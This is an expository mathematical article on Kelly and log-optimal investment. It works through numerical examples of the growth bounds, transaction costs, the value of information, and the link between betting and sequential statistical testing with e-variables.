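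Part of his rule does carry over. Multiplying the Kuhn–Tucker condition for asset i by b*ᵢ gives

b*ᵢ = E[b*ᵢXᵢ/R*].

The right-hand side is the asset's expected share of the portfolio at the end of the period, before rebalancing. In the example, the stock's share moves from a half to either two-thirds or one-third, which average a half. In a race, the winning horse's share becomes 1 and every other share becomes 0, so a horse's expected final share is its probability of winning. This gives proportional betting.

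The equation also gives a way to compute b*. *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return* (Cover, 1984) repeatedly replaces each fraction with its expected share of wealth at the end of the period. Starting from 25% in the stock, the first two steps give 27.1% and 29.2%. In a horse race, a single step reaches b* from any starting point that bets on every horse.

### The formula in continuous time

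In continuous-time models, prices move at every instant and investors can trade at every instant. Growth rates are in natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or 0.693. Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, derives the growth rate of a portfolio in such a market as

g = r + π·μ − ½|σᵀπ|².

The symbols have the following meanings.

- r is the interest rate on cash.
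- π lists the fractions of wealth in the risky assets, with the rest in cash. The fractions can be negative or add up to more than 1, so the investor may sell short or borrow.
- μ lists the expected returns of the risky assets in excess of r.
- σ is the volatility matrix. Its entry in row i and column j measures how strongly asset i responds to random shock j. The shocks are independent Brownian motions, which are continuous random walks.
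- σᵀ is σ with its rows and columns exchanged, so σᵀπ lists the portfolio's exposure to each shock. The sum of the squared exposures, |σᵀπ|², is the variance of the portfolio's return per unit of time.

The variance term comes from the curvature of the logarithm. For a small return x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. Over a short interval, the average of x² is the variance times the length of the interval, and higher powers of x are negligible. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for functions of Brownian motion, makes this exact.

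To find the maximum, let θ be a list of numbers, one per shock, that satisfies μ = σθ. It is called the market price of risk, and it gives the expected excess return per unit of exposure to each shock. Such a θ exists if no combination of the risky assets is free of risk. If several lists satisfy the equation, θ is the shortest. Then π·μ = (σᵀπ)·θ, and completing the square gives

g = r + ½|θ|² − ½|θ − σᵀπ|².

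The last term is zero when σᵀπ* = θ, so the maximum growth rate is r + ½|θ|². For this portfolio, each asset's excess return equals its covariance with the portfolio's return, which is the continuous-time version of E[Xᵢ/R*] = 1.

With one risky asset, the best fraction is μ/σ² and the maximum growth rate is r + μ²/(2σ²). For example, if cash earns 2% a year and a stock has an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the best fraction is 125%. The investor borrows a quarter of their wealth, and the portfolio grows at 5.125% a year, only slightly more than the 5% from holding the stock alone. Sharma notes that an investor who cannot borrow or sell short has to solve a constrained quadratic problem instead.

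The formula also comes close to the answer for the stock that doubles or halves. That stock's log return is plus or minus 0.693, so the matching continuous-time stock has σ = 0.693 and zero long-run growth, which requires μ = σ²/2. With r = 0, the best fraction is again a half, and the portfolio's growth rate is σ²/8 = 0.060, or 0.087 bits.

### The need for the full distribution

In discrete time, the investor needs the whole joint distribution of returns, not just their averages and variances. Suppose a stock pays 1.7 times the amount invested with probability 25/34 and otherwise becomes worthless. Its expected gross return is 1.25 and its standard deviation is 0.75, the same as for the stock that doubles or halves. But the best share to hold alongside cash is 36% instead of 50%, because of the chance of total loss. The continuous-time formula needs only expected returns, variances and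 covariances because it assumes that prices never jump.

Even those can be hard to know. In the example with 20% volatility, lowering the stock's excess return from 5% to 3% reduces the best fraction from 125% to 75%. Vajda and Osterreicher show that if returns are independent draws from one distribution, an investor can estimate the log-optimal portfolio from past returns, and the estimate converges to the true portfolio with probability one.

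If returns depend on the past, the investor has to use the distribution conditional on what has happened so far, and the best fractions change from period to period. *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) studies the simpler strategy of cycling through a fixed list of portfolios and extends the Kuhn–Tucker conditions to it.

### Trading costs

The derivations so far also assume that trading is free. In the cash-and-stock example, the investor trades a sixth of their wealth every period, so a 1% charge on each trade would lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.085 to about 0.083 bits. In continuous time, however, keeping the fractions exactly constant requires an unlimited amount of trading, so any proportional charge would bankrupt the investor at once.

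The best policy is to trade only when the stock's share leaves a band around the cost-free target π*. Gerhold, Muhle-Karbe and Schachermayer (2010), in *The dual optimizer for the growth-optimal portfolio under transaction costs*, calculated the band for one stock with constant expected return and volatility, when investors sell at a price a fraction λ below the buying price. For small λ, the band extends on each side of π* by about

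(¾ π*²(1 − π*)² λ)^(1/3).

With a target of 50% and a 1% trading cost, the investor doesn't trade while the stock's share is within 7.8 percentage points of the target, or between about 42% and 58%. If the stock's volatility is 20%, the cost lowers the portfolio's growth advantage over cash from 0.5% to 0.488% a year.

The band is wide because the growth curve is flat near its peak. A portfolio that strays from its target by d loses growth in proportion to d², while the cost of trading at the edges of a band of half-width d is proportional to λ/d. The total loss is smallest when d is proportional to the cube root of λ, where trading costs make up two-thirds of it. Kallsen and Muhle-Karbe (2013), in *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs*, found the same two-thirds share when the target, the volatility and the cost all vary over time. Their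 derivation is heuristic, and they left a rigorous proof for future research.

Iyengar and Cover found that in a race, a small cost λ reduces growth by an amount proportional to λ. In continuous time, the reduction is proportional to λ^(2/3), so cutting the cost by a factor of eight cuts the lost growth only by a factor of four.

A race is also easier to solve than a general market. After each race, all the investor's wealth is in the winner, whatever they bet, so today's bets do not affect which trades they will need tomorrow. They can maximise the expected log return after costs one period at a time. In a general market, today's portfolio determines tomorrow's starting position, so the investor has to plan ahead. Iyengar and Cover report that the solution again involves a region around the cost-free portfolio, and that an investor outside it should trade only as far as its boundary.

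More recently, Jelito and Stettner (2026), in *Long-run risk-sensitive portfolio optimisation with proportional transaction costs*, allow prices to jump and let investors rebalance only at random times. They solve the problem for investors who are averse to risk in their long-run growth, and show that this problem approaches Kelly's problem with transaction costs as that aversion shrinks to zero.

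## What wrong beliefs cost and what extra information is worth

In a horse race, a gambler who bets in proportions b when the true probabilities are p loses exactly D(p‖b) bits of growth, and a signal adds exactly its mutual information with the winner. When several assets pay at once, these quantities are upper limits on the loss and the gain, as Barron and Cover (1988) proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*. An exact formula for growth shows why the actual loss and gain are often much smaller.

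### The cost of wrong beliefs

Suppose the true distribution of returns is P, but an investor believes it is Q and holds the portfolio that is log-optimal for Q. Let R_Q be the gross return of that portfolio and R_P the gross return of the portfolio that is log-optimal for P. The growth lost to the mistake is the expected value of log(R_P/R_Q) under P, and Barron and Cover's bound is

E_P[log(R_P/R_Q)] ≤ D(P‖Q).

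To prove it, write p and q for the probabilities of an outcome under P and Q, and split the logarithm:

log(R_P/R_Q) = log[(R_P/R_Q) × (q/p)] + log(p/q).

Under P, the expected value of log(p/q) is D(P‖Q). By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of the other logarithm, log[(R_P/R_Q) × (q/p)], is at most log E_P[(R_P/R_Q) × (q/p)]. Multiplying by q/p turns an average under P into an average under Q, so the expectation inside the logarithm is at most E_Q[R_P/R_Q]. The investor's portfolio is log-optimal under Q, so E_Q[R_P/R_Q] is at most 1 by the numéraire property, and its logarithm is at most zero. The expected growth lost by acting on Q instead of P, E_P[log(R_P/R_Q)], is therefore at most D(P‖Q).

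In the market with cash and a stock that doubles or halves with equal probability, the best portfolio is half stock and half cash, and it grows at 0.085 bits per period. An investor who thinks the stock doubles with some other probability loses the following amounts of growth.

| Believed chance of doubling | Share in stock | Growth lost, bits | D(P‖Q), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
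| 60% | 80% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 66.7% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.737 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.085 | infinite |

Up to a belief of two-thirds, the loss equals the bound, as in a race. Above two-thirds, the investor already holds only stock and cannot borrow to buy more, so a bigger mistake does not increase the loss.

An investor who misjudges how far all the assets will rise together, but is right about how they will do relative to each other, loses no growth. This is because multiplying every asset's return by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of any two portfolios' returns. Barron and Cover therefore replace P and Q in the bound with the distributions of the returns after each return is divided by the sum of them all.

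The bound also covers investors who learn. Over n periods, the expected total loss is at most the relative entropy between the true and believed distributions of the whole sequence of returns. If an investor's estimates improve enough that this relative entropy divided by n shrinks to zero, the investor reaches the same long-run growth rate as someone who knew P from the start. Suppose an investor does not know how often the stock doubles, and after k doublings in n periods estimates the chance of another as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This rule gives every sequence of n results at least 1/(n + 1) of its true probability, so the expected total loss is at most log₂(n + 1). Over 1,000 periods, that is at most about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per period.

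In continuous time, the growth lost by holding the wrong portfolio equals a relative entropy exactly, as Sharma shows.

### The value of a signal

The bound on the value of a signal follows from the bound on wrong beliefs. After a signal y, the returns have the distribution P(X|y). An investor who has not seen the signal still invests for P(X), and this wrong belief lowers the growth rate by at most D(P(X|y)‖P(X)). The average of this relative entropy over all signals is the mutual information I(X;Y), so seeing the signal adds at most I(X;Y) to the growth rate. As Barron and Cover put it, each bit of information at most doubles the investor's wealth.

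Suppose a tipster always predicts correctly whether the stock will double or halve. An investor with these tips holds only stock before each rise and only cash before each fall. The growth rate is then ½ log₂2 + ½ log₂1 = 0.5 bits, which is 0.415 bits more than without the tips, although each tip carries one bit of information.

| Tipster's accuracy | Information in the tip, bits | Growth added, bits |
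|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 66.7% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.315 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.415 |

The other 0.585 bits are missing because the investor cannot borrow or sell short. With borrowing, they could put twice their wealth into the stock before a certain rise and triple their money. With short selling, they could sell short as much stock as they have wealth before a certain fall and finish with 1.5 times their money. The growth rate would then be ½ log₂3 + ½ log₂1.5 = 1.085 bits, exactly one bit above the rate without tips. The gain is a full bit only because the market has as many assets as outcomes.

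A signal can also be worth nothing. In an example from Barron and Cover, cash always returns 1 and a stock returns either ½ or ¾, with equal probability. Knowing which it will be is one bit of information, but the investor should hold cash either way.

In *Portfolio Growth Rate and Ergodic Capacity of Fading Channels*, Tepedelenlioglu (2021) derived a second limit that handles this case. Knowing which asset will do best is the most useful information an investor can have, so no signal can add more growth than the entropy of the best asset's identity. In Barron and Cover's example, cash is always best, so the entropy is zero and the limit is exact. In the market with the doubling stock, cash and stock are each best half the time, so the limit is one bit, no tighter than the mutual-information limit. The entropy limit matters most when returns can take a continuous range of values. A signal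 that reveals them exactly then carries infinite information, but with m assets it can still add at most log₂m bits of growth.

An investor can't determine whether a signal is worth paying for by testing whether it is statistically dependent on returns, because a signal may be related to returns and still be useless. Tepedelenlioglu proposes a test based on the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which requires only the portfolio the investor would hold without the signal. For the half-stock portfolio, the stock's expected return relative to the portfolio is 1. When a tipster who is right 60% of the time predicts a rise, this rises to 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.067, so the investor should buy more stock and the tip has value.

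When signals arrive over time, mutual information can be a very loose limit because it includes what a signal reveals about past returns. A newspaper that prints yesterday's stock move shares almost one bit per day with the sequence of returns, but it has no value if the moves are independent. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) gives a tighter limit, called directed information. For each period, it includes only what the signals so far reveal about the coming return beyond what past returns already reveal, so it is zero for the newspaper.

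### An exact formula for growth

These bounds compare one portfolio with another. We can derive a formula for the growth rate of a single portfolio b by considering where its money ends up.

At the end of a period, asset i is worth bᵢXᵢ per unit of starting wealth, so its share of the portfolio is

sᵢ = bᵢXᵢ/R, where R = b·X.

We draw one dollar at random from the portfolio at the end of the period and call its asset the "pick". Given the returns, the pick is asset i with probability sᵢ.

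Rearranging the definition gives R = Xᵢ × bᵢ/sᵢ for every asset with a positive share. Taking logarithms and averaging over the pick,

log R = Σ sᵢ log Xᵢ − Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/bᵢ).

The second sum is D(s‖b), the relative entropy from the final shares to the starting fractions. The final shares vary with the returns. Let s̄ᵢ be their average over all possible returns, which is also the overall probability that the pick is asset i. Writing sᵢ/bᵢ as (sᵢ/s̄ᵢ) × (s̄ᵢ/bᵢ) and taking expectations splits E[D(s‖b)] into the mutual information between the pick and the returns, and the relative entropy D(s̄‖b). The growth rate of any portfolio is therefore

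**G(b) = E[log X_pick] − I(pick; X) − D(s̄‖b).**

For half cash and half stock, two-thirds of the final wealth is in stock after a rise and one-third after a fall.

- The pick's log return is 1 if it is stock after a rise, −1 if it is stock after a fall, and 0 if it is cash. Its expected value is ½ × ⅔ − ½ × ⅓ = 0.167 bits.
- The pick is equally likely to be cash or stock overall, which is 1 bit of entropy. Once the returns are known, the entropy is 0.918 bits. The mutual information is 0.082 bits.
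- The average shares are the same as the starting fractions, so D(s̄‖b) is zero.

The growth rate is 0.167 − 0.082 − 0 = 0.085 bits, as before.

In a horse race, all the final wealth is on the winner, so the pick is always the winning horse. Its expected log return is Σ pᵢ log₂oᵢ, its mutual information with the result is the entropy H(p), and its average distribution is p. The formula becomes

G(b) = Σ pᵢ log₂oᵢ − H(p) − D(p‖b),

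which is Kelly's. The pick does not depend on how the gambler bets, provided there is some money on every horse, so the bets affect only D(p‖b). In other markets, changing the portfolio also changes the pick.

The formula explains why Cover's algorithm for finding the log-optimal portfolio works. Each step replaces b with s̄, the average final shares. If the pick stayed the same, this would remove D(s̄‖b) and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Updating the pick to match the new portfolio cannot lower the growth rate, because the final shares maximise Σ sᵢ log Xᵢ − D(s‖b) over all possible shares. Campbell and Wong (2025), in *A Mathematical Study of the Excess Growth Rate*, state this maximum as a variational formula and note that the maximiser is unique. So each step raises the growth rate by at least D(s̄‖b). For example, one step from 25% in stock to 27.1% must add at least 0.0017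 bits, and actually adds 0.0034. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, show that after T steps the remaining shortfall is at most of order 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier authors had proved the same rate for this problem, but Chu and Li's proof also covers similar algorithms for market equilibria and for error rates in communication.

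### Portfolios and the price of attention

The log-optimal portfolio also solves a problem in which a person must choose a single asset each period and their payoff is its log return. Before choosing, they can study the market as closely as they like, but each bit of mutual information between their choice and the returns reduces their payoff by one unit. Economists call this rational inattention with Shannon costs.

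Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, proved that this problem is equivalent to log-optimal investment. The person chooses each asset with a probability equal to its fraction in a log-optimal portfolio. The problems are equivalent because the best b for any given pick is the pick's own average distribution, which makes D(s̄‖b) zero. This leaves the expected log return of the pick minus its mutual information with the returns, which is the inattentive person's net payoff, to be maximised.

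In the cash-and-stock market, a perfect signal would earn the person 0.5 bits per period, but the full bit of information it provides is subtracted from that payoff. The best choice is a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, which earns 0.167 bits and provides 0.082 bits of information, for a net payoff of 0.085 bits. With this signal, the person chooses stock half the time. An investor with a half-stock portfolio achieves a growth rate of 0.085 bits without learning anything.

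An earlier version of the paper, Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), uses the equivalence to identify when Barron and Cover's bounds are exact. The condition depends on the probability of each outcome given which asset is picked, under the log-optimal portfolio. Here, the chance that the stock doubled is two-thirds if the pick is stock and one-third if it is cash. The loss from a wrong belief equals the relative entropy if the belief is a weighted average of these conditional distributions, which here means any chance of doubling between one-third and two-thirds. A signal is worth its full mutual information if every belief it can lead to meets the same condition. Such a signal leaves the average portfolio unchanged. With a 60% tipster, for example, the investor holds 80% stock after one tip and 20% after the other.

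In a race, the horse picked is always the winner, so each pick corresponds to a distribution that gives one horse probability 1. Every set of probabilities is a weighted average of these distributions, so Kelly's equalities always hold. With more outcomes than assets, however, the condition rules out almost all beliefs, because weighted averages of so few distributions form only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible beliefs.

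Steiner and colleagues also apply the result to inequality in a large population where each person randomly puts all their money into either cash or stock each period. The population's total wealth grows at the same rate as the half-stock portfolio, but nearly all of it ends up with people who held stock in two-thirds of the rises and only one-third of the falls. These people's share of the population shrinks by 0.082 bits, or about 5.5%, per period. Someone who studied only the rich would wrongly conclude that they had paid for good information rather than been lucky.

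The equivalence also lets us answer questions about attention by studying portfolios. In *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks which changes to a person's payoffs make them choose the safe option more often in every choice between one safe and one risky option. Making the utility function more concave, the usual definition of greater risk aversion, is not enough. Suppose cash returns 1 and a stock returns ½ or 4 with equal probability. The log-optimal share in stock is then 5/6. Replacing every return with its square root, which is a concave change, raises that share to 100%. In the attention problem, this change halves every payoff but leaves the cost of information the same. Learning when the stock will do badly is no longer worth that cost, so the person always chooses the stock, which has the higher average payoff.

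### Money, entropy and divergence

Stiffelman argues that Kelly's formula for a race extends to every market. In this account, the growth rate of a portfolio b is

money − H(b*) − D(b*‖b),

where b* is the log-optimal portfolio, the money term depends only on the market, and H(b*) is the entropy of the fractions in b*. The portfolio would then affect growth only through its divergence from b*, and investing would be a compression problem.

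The exact formula does not support this. The middle three columns of the table give the exact formula's terms for portfolios of cash and the doubling stock, and the last column gives the growth rate that Stiffelman's formula implies. All figures are in bits per period.

| Share in stock | True growth rate | E[log X_pick] | I(pick; X) | D(s̄‖b) | Stiffelman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
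| 10% | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 0.002 | −0.652 |
| 25% | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.062 | 0.002 | −0.123 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.085 |

All three terms change with the portfolio. Moving from 50% to 25% stock lowers growth by 0.020 bits, and D(s̄‖b) accounts for less than a tenth of that. Stiffelman's formula gives a loss of 0.208 bits, about ten times too high. The formula is correct at the log-optimal portfolio and for every portfolio in a horse race.

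The error comes from a step in the derivation. Stiffelman expands the portfolio's return over n periods into a sum over sequences, each of which names one asset per period. Holding the portfolio is equivalent to dividing the starting money among these sequences and, each period, reinvesting each share in the asset its sequence names, as in the card-betting example. For large n, nearly all the starting money is on sequences that name each asset about as often as its fraction in b. But to calculate the growth of b, Stiffelman keeps only the sequences that match b*. With 25% in stock, most of the starting money is on sequences that name the stock about 25% of the time, and most of the final wealth is on those that name it about 27% of the time. Because b* has 50% in stock, the formula counts only the sequences that name it 50% of the time. An investor who holds only cash has no money on these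 sequences, so the formula gives a growth rate of minus infinity even though the investor's wealth never changes.

Since every sequence has a value of at least zero, leaving some out can only understate wealth. The divergence is therefore an upper limit on the growth lost:

G(b*) − G(b) ≤ D(b*‖b).

A direct proof uses the final shares s* of the log-optimal portfolio. The ratio R/R* equals Σ s*ᵢ(bᵢ/b*ᵢ) plus any return from assets that b* leaves out. By Jensen's inequality, log(R/R*) is at least Σ s*ᵢ log(bᵢ/b*ᵢ). The average of s* is b*, so the expected value of log(R/R*) is at least −D(b*‖b).

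An upper limit is not enough to support Stiffelman's interpretation of backtests, in which the difference in log growth between two strategies measures the difference in their divergence from b*. Log growth and divergence can even rank strategies in opposite orders. If the stock doubles only 40% of the time, the best share in stock is 20%. Holding half stock has a divergence of 0.278 bits and loses 0.015 bits per period, while holding only cash has an infinite divergence and loses nothing.

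Stiffelman's other main result does not need the faulty step. For venture capital, where nobody can estimate the full distribution of returns, Stiffelman suggests investing in each company in proportion to its chance of being the best of the group. Compared with the log-optimal portfolio, this rule loses at most the entropy of those chances in growth. Let wᵢ be the chance that company i is best. If it is, the portfolio returns at least wᵢ times the best return available, so its expected log return is at most −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ below that of always holding the winner. The log-optimal portfolio cannot beat always holding the winner, so the rule trails it by no more than the same amount.

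This guarantee is useful when one company is very likely to be best, or when the winners' returns are so large that a few bits hardly matter. In a market with modest returns, the guarantee can still allow a loss. If the doubling stock rises only a third of the time, the rule puts a third of the money into it and loses 0.037 bits per period, while the log-optimal portfolio is all cash.

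## Growth as the distance from fair prices

At a racetrack that takes no cut of the bets, the best growth rate is D(p‖r), the relative entropy from the true probabilities p to the probabilities r implied by the odds. Other markets don't quote a probability for each outcome. In those markets, the best growth rate is the relative entropy from the true distribution to the nearest distribution that would make every asset's price fair. Statisticians use the same result to design tests in which a bettor's winnings count as evidence against a hypothesis.

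### A ceiling from every fair distribution

We call a distribution Q fair if no asset has an expected gross return above 1 under Q, meaning E_Q[Xᵢ] ≤ 1 for every i. If cash earns interest, we measure all returns in units of cash. A portfolio's return R is a weighted average of the assets' returns, so E_Q[R] is also at most 1.

Let P be the true distribution, and write p and q for the probabilities of an outcome under P and Q. Splitting the logarithm as in the proof of the bound on wrong beliefs, and applying Jensen's inequality, gives

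E_P[log R] = E_P[log(R × q/p)] + E_P[log(p/q)] ≤ log E_Q[R] + D(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖Q).

Every fair distribution therefore puts a ceiling on the growth of every portfolio. The lowest ceiling comes from the fair distribution nearest to P.

The log-optimal portfolio reaches that ceiling. Let R* = b*·X be its gross return, and define Q* by dividing the true probability of each outcome by R*:

q* = p/R*.

Then E_Q*[Xᵢ] = E_P[Xᵢ/R*], which is at most 1 by the numéraire property, so Q* is fair. Its relative entropy from P is E_P[log(p/q*)] = E_P[log R*], the growth rate of the log-optimal portfolio. The highest growth rate therefore equals the smallest relative entropy, which makes the two optimisation problems duals. Q* is the reverse information projection of P onto the fair distributions, "reverse" because the minimisation is over the second argument of D.

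In a race, R* is pᵢ/rᵢ when horse i wins, so Q* is r.

### Finding the nearest fair distribution

Take cash and the stock that doubles or halves with equal probability. If the chance of doubling is q, the stock's expected gross return is 2q + ½(1 − q), which is at most 1 when q is at most 1/3. All these values of q are fair, but only 1/3 makes the expected return exactly 1, and it is also the nearest to the true value of ½. The relative entropy is

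D = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ⅓) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ⅔) = 0.085 bits,

which is the growth rate of the half-stock portfolio. Dividing the true probabilities by that portfolio's returns of 1.5 and 0.75 gives the same Q*, (1/3, 2/3).

The total mass of Q* can be less than 1. It equals E_P[1/R*], which by the Kuhn–Tucker conditions is 1 if the investor holds some cash but can be lower if they hold none. For example, when the stock doubles 80% of the time and halves otherwise, an investor who cannot borrow holds only stock, and their wealth grows at 0.6 bits per period. Q* assigns 0.8/2 = 0.4 to doubling and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to halving, for a total of 0.8. Among fair distributions with a total of 1, the nearest has a 1/3 chance of doubling and gives an upper bound on growth of 0.663 bits per period. An investor who can borrow reaches that rate by putting 140% of their wealth into the stock.

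With more outcomes than assets, many distributions make the stock's expected return exactly 1. Suppose the stock returns 2, 1 or ½ with equal probability. The best share to hold in stock is again a half, and the growth rate is ⅓ log₂(9/8) = 0.057 bits. The stock's expected return would be 1 under any distribution that makes halving twice as likely as doubling, whatever the chance that the price stays the same.

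| Chances of doubling, no change and halving | D(P‖Q), bits |
|---|---|
| 1/9, 2/3, 2/9 | 0.390 |
| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.138 |
| 2/9, 1/3, 4/9 | 0.057 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.082 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | infinite |

The minimum is at (2/9, 1/3, 4/9). Dividing each outcome's true probability, 1/3, by the portfolio's return in that outcome (1.5, 1 and 0.75 respectively) gives the same values.

If a bookmaker starts taking bets on the three outcomes at the odds in one of the other rows, the investor can bet as in a horse race, and the best growth rate rises to the D in that row. For instance, if the bookmaker puts the chance of no change at 1/4, that bet is underpriced and the investor gains 0.025 bits per period. The investor has no use for the new bets only at the odds in the middle row.

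### Winnings as evidence

A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test tries to refute, such as that a coin is fair, and it consists of one or more probability distributions. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) describes a test as a bet against the null hypothesis. A ticket costs one dollar and pays E dollars, where E is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. The payout E, called an e-variable, is the gross return of an asset that would not be a favourable investment if the null were true.

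If the null is true, a ticket pays $20 or more at most one time in 20, because otherwise its expected payout would exceed a dollar. A statistician who rejects the null when E reaches 20 therefore rejects a true null at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the null is that a coin is fair, and the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time. The log-optimal ticket pays the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6/0.5 = $1.20 on heads and 0.4/0.5 = $0.80 on tails. This is Kelly's 20% stake. A bettor who reinvests everything has, after any number of tosses, a fortune equal to the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable those tosses are for the 60/40 coin than for a fair one. It grows at 0.029 bits per toss and needs to gain log₂20 = 4.32 bits, which takes between 149 and 158 tosses on average. (The range allows for the last toss carrying the fortune past 20.)

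A bettor who misjudges the coin gathers evidence more slowly, or not at all. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the growth rate follows Kelly's formula, D(p‖r) − D(p‖b), where r is now the null hypothesis instead of the odds, and b is the bettor's hypothesis. Someone who bets as if the coin landed heads 80% of the time loses 0.122 bits per toss and will probably never reject the null, even though it is false.

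### When the null contains many distributions

If a ticket's expected payout is at most a dollar under each of two distributions, it is also at most a dollar under any mixture of them. The best bet therefore depends on mixtures of the null's distributions as well as on each one alone. Grünwald and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the log-optimal e-variable is the likelihood ratio between P and the mixture of null distributions nearest to P in relative entropy. If the true distribution is also known only to lie in some set, they choose the ticket with the highest worst-case growth. Under further conditions, this is the likelihood ratio between the nearest pair of mixtures, one from each set.

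Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, removed the conditions on P and the null. For any P and any null, they showed that there is an e-variable E* such that E_P[E/E*] is at most 1 for every other e-variable E. They call it the numéraire e-variable, after the portfolio with the same property. Dividing P by E* gives the reverse information projection, whose total mass may again be less than 1. (Their letters are the reverse of those here, with P for the null and Q for the truth.)

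One example is the null hypothesis that a quantity Z between 0 and 1 has a mean of at most 0.4. Earlier theory required a single reference distribution that covers every distribution in the null, but this null contains too many for one to exist. An asset that pays Z/0.4 for each dollar invested has an expected return of at most 1 under the null, and the bettor divides their money between it and cash. If Z is in fact uniform between 0 and 1, the best share in the asset is 49%. Wealth then grows at 0.088 bits per observation and takes at least 49 observations on average to reach 20 times its starting value.

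Larsson and colleagues conjectured that no e-variable for this null pays more than every such mixture of cash and the asset. They proved it in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (2025), for any null that consists of all distributions under which a finite list of functions g₁, …, g_d have expectations of at most zero. Every e-variable then pays at most

1 + π₁g₁ + … + π_d g_d

for some numbers πᵢ that are not negative. If gᵢ = Xᵢ − 1, the null is the set of fair distributions for a market, and the formula is the return on a portfolio that holds a fraction πᵢ in each asset and the rest in cash. The fractions can add up to more than 1, so the bettor may borrow as long as their wealth cannot become negative. Apart from this freedom to borrow, testing whether a market's prices are fair is the same problem as investing in it.

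The theorem also identifies nulls that nobody can test by betting. If Z can take any real value and the null says only that its mean is zero, then any stake on Z risks an unlimited loss, so the only safe choice is to hold cash. If the null also limits the variance of Z, useful bets exist, because the bettor can combine a stake on Z with one on its square.

### Betting on blocks of data

A bet that is useless on one observation may work on several at once. Suppose the null is that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. No bet on a single toss can make wealth grow, because a fair coin is an equal mixture of the two null coins. But two tosses of either null coin match 58% of the time, against 50% for a fair coin, so betting on pairs can gain 0.019 bits per pair.

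Longer blocks distinguish the coins better. In *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (2026), Ram and Ramdas proved that the best possible growth rate is the limit, as the blocks lengthen, of the relative entropy per observation to an enlarged null. The enlarged null contains every distribution under which all the original null's e-variables have an expected value of at most 1. In the coin example, the best rate is 0.126 bits per toss, the relative entropy from a fair coin to either null coin. The best rate equals the relative entropy to the nearest member of the original null whenever that null is weakly compact, which roughly means that it contains its limits and no probability escapes to infinity. Without such a condition, the best rate can be lower. Ram and Ramdas give an example in which every member of the null is some distance from the truth, yet no bettor can make money grow.

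The growth rate determines how quickly a test can finish. Let α be the largest acceptable chance of a false rejection. For data between 0 and 1, *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) describes a test of the mean that needs no prior knowledge of P. After n observations, the tester multiplies n by the relative entropy from the observed frequencies to the nearest null distribution, and rejects the null if the result exceeds log(1/α) plus a term that grows like log n. As α shrinks, the average number of observations approaches log(1/α) divided by the relative entropy from P to the null, which is the best any test can do.

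Earlier work had shown that log-optimal bets lead to the fastest tests in this sense. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, proved the converse by having a bettor buy tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular test rejects. If the test makes a false rejection with probability at most α, its ticket is worth at most α dollars under the null. The bettor buys tickets on tests with α equal to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, spending an amount proportional to 1/k² on the k-th. If the tests are as fast as possible, the bettor's wealth grows at the optimal rate. With only one ticket of each kind, wealth would grow too slowly to have a positive growth rate. Tests that are fast only on average are not enough either, because a few very early rejections can offset many late ones.

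### Growth or classical power

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null. Classical statistics fixes the number of observations and the false rejection rate α in advance, then maximises power. Larsson and colleagues' theorem on constraints implies that every classical test that cannot be improved is the payout of a bettor who starts with α dollars and can collect at most one dollar. The test's power is the expected payout under P. When α is 0.05, the bettor wants to turn five cents into a dollar as often as possible by a fixed date, and does not mind losing the five cents otherwise.

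For 150 tosses of the 60/40 coin, the classical 5% test rejects fairness at 86 or more heads and has a power of about 77%. The log-optimal bettor's fortune is at least 20 after 150 tosses only with 90 or more heads, which the 60/40 coin produces just over half the time. A fair coin does so only about 0.9% of the time, so the bettor's false rejection rate is less than a fifth of the 5% limit.

Maximising growth avoids the classical bettor's total losses. Grünwald and colleagues point out that the most powerful classical test, treated as an e-variable, has the worst possible growth rate. It pays $20 if it rejects and nothing otherwise, so a single failure to reject wipes out all earlier winnings.

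A log-optimal bettor who falls short of the threshold for rejection can keep betting. If a first trial ends with an e-value of 18, the researchers can run a second one because the first looked promising, and multiply the two e-values. Another team with a different hypothesis about the effect can run the second trial instead. The limit on false rejections still holds, because no rule for when to stop playing makes a fair game profitable. With an ordinary p-value, the limit no longer holds if researchers decide to collect more data after seeing the first results.

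Grünwald and colleagues also compared the two approaches for the mean of normally distributed data with known variance 1. A standard two-sided 5% test rejects a mean of zero when the observed average is more than 1.96/√n from zero. An e-variable they designed for high growth and reasonable power requires a distance of about 2.72/√n, so at a given observed average it needs nearly twice as many observations to reject. For the t-test, however, they found in preliminary experiments that the two approaches needed about the same amount of data once the tester could stop early.

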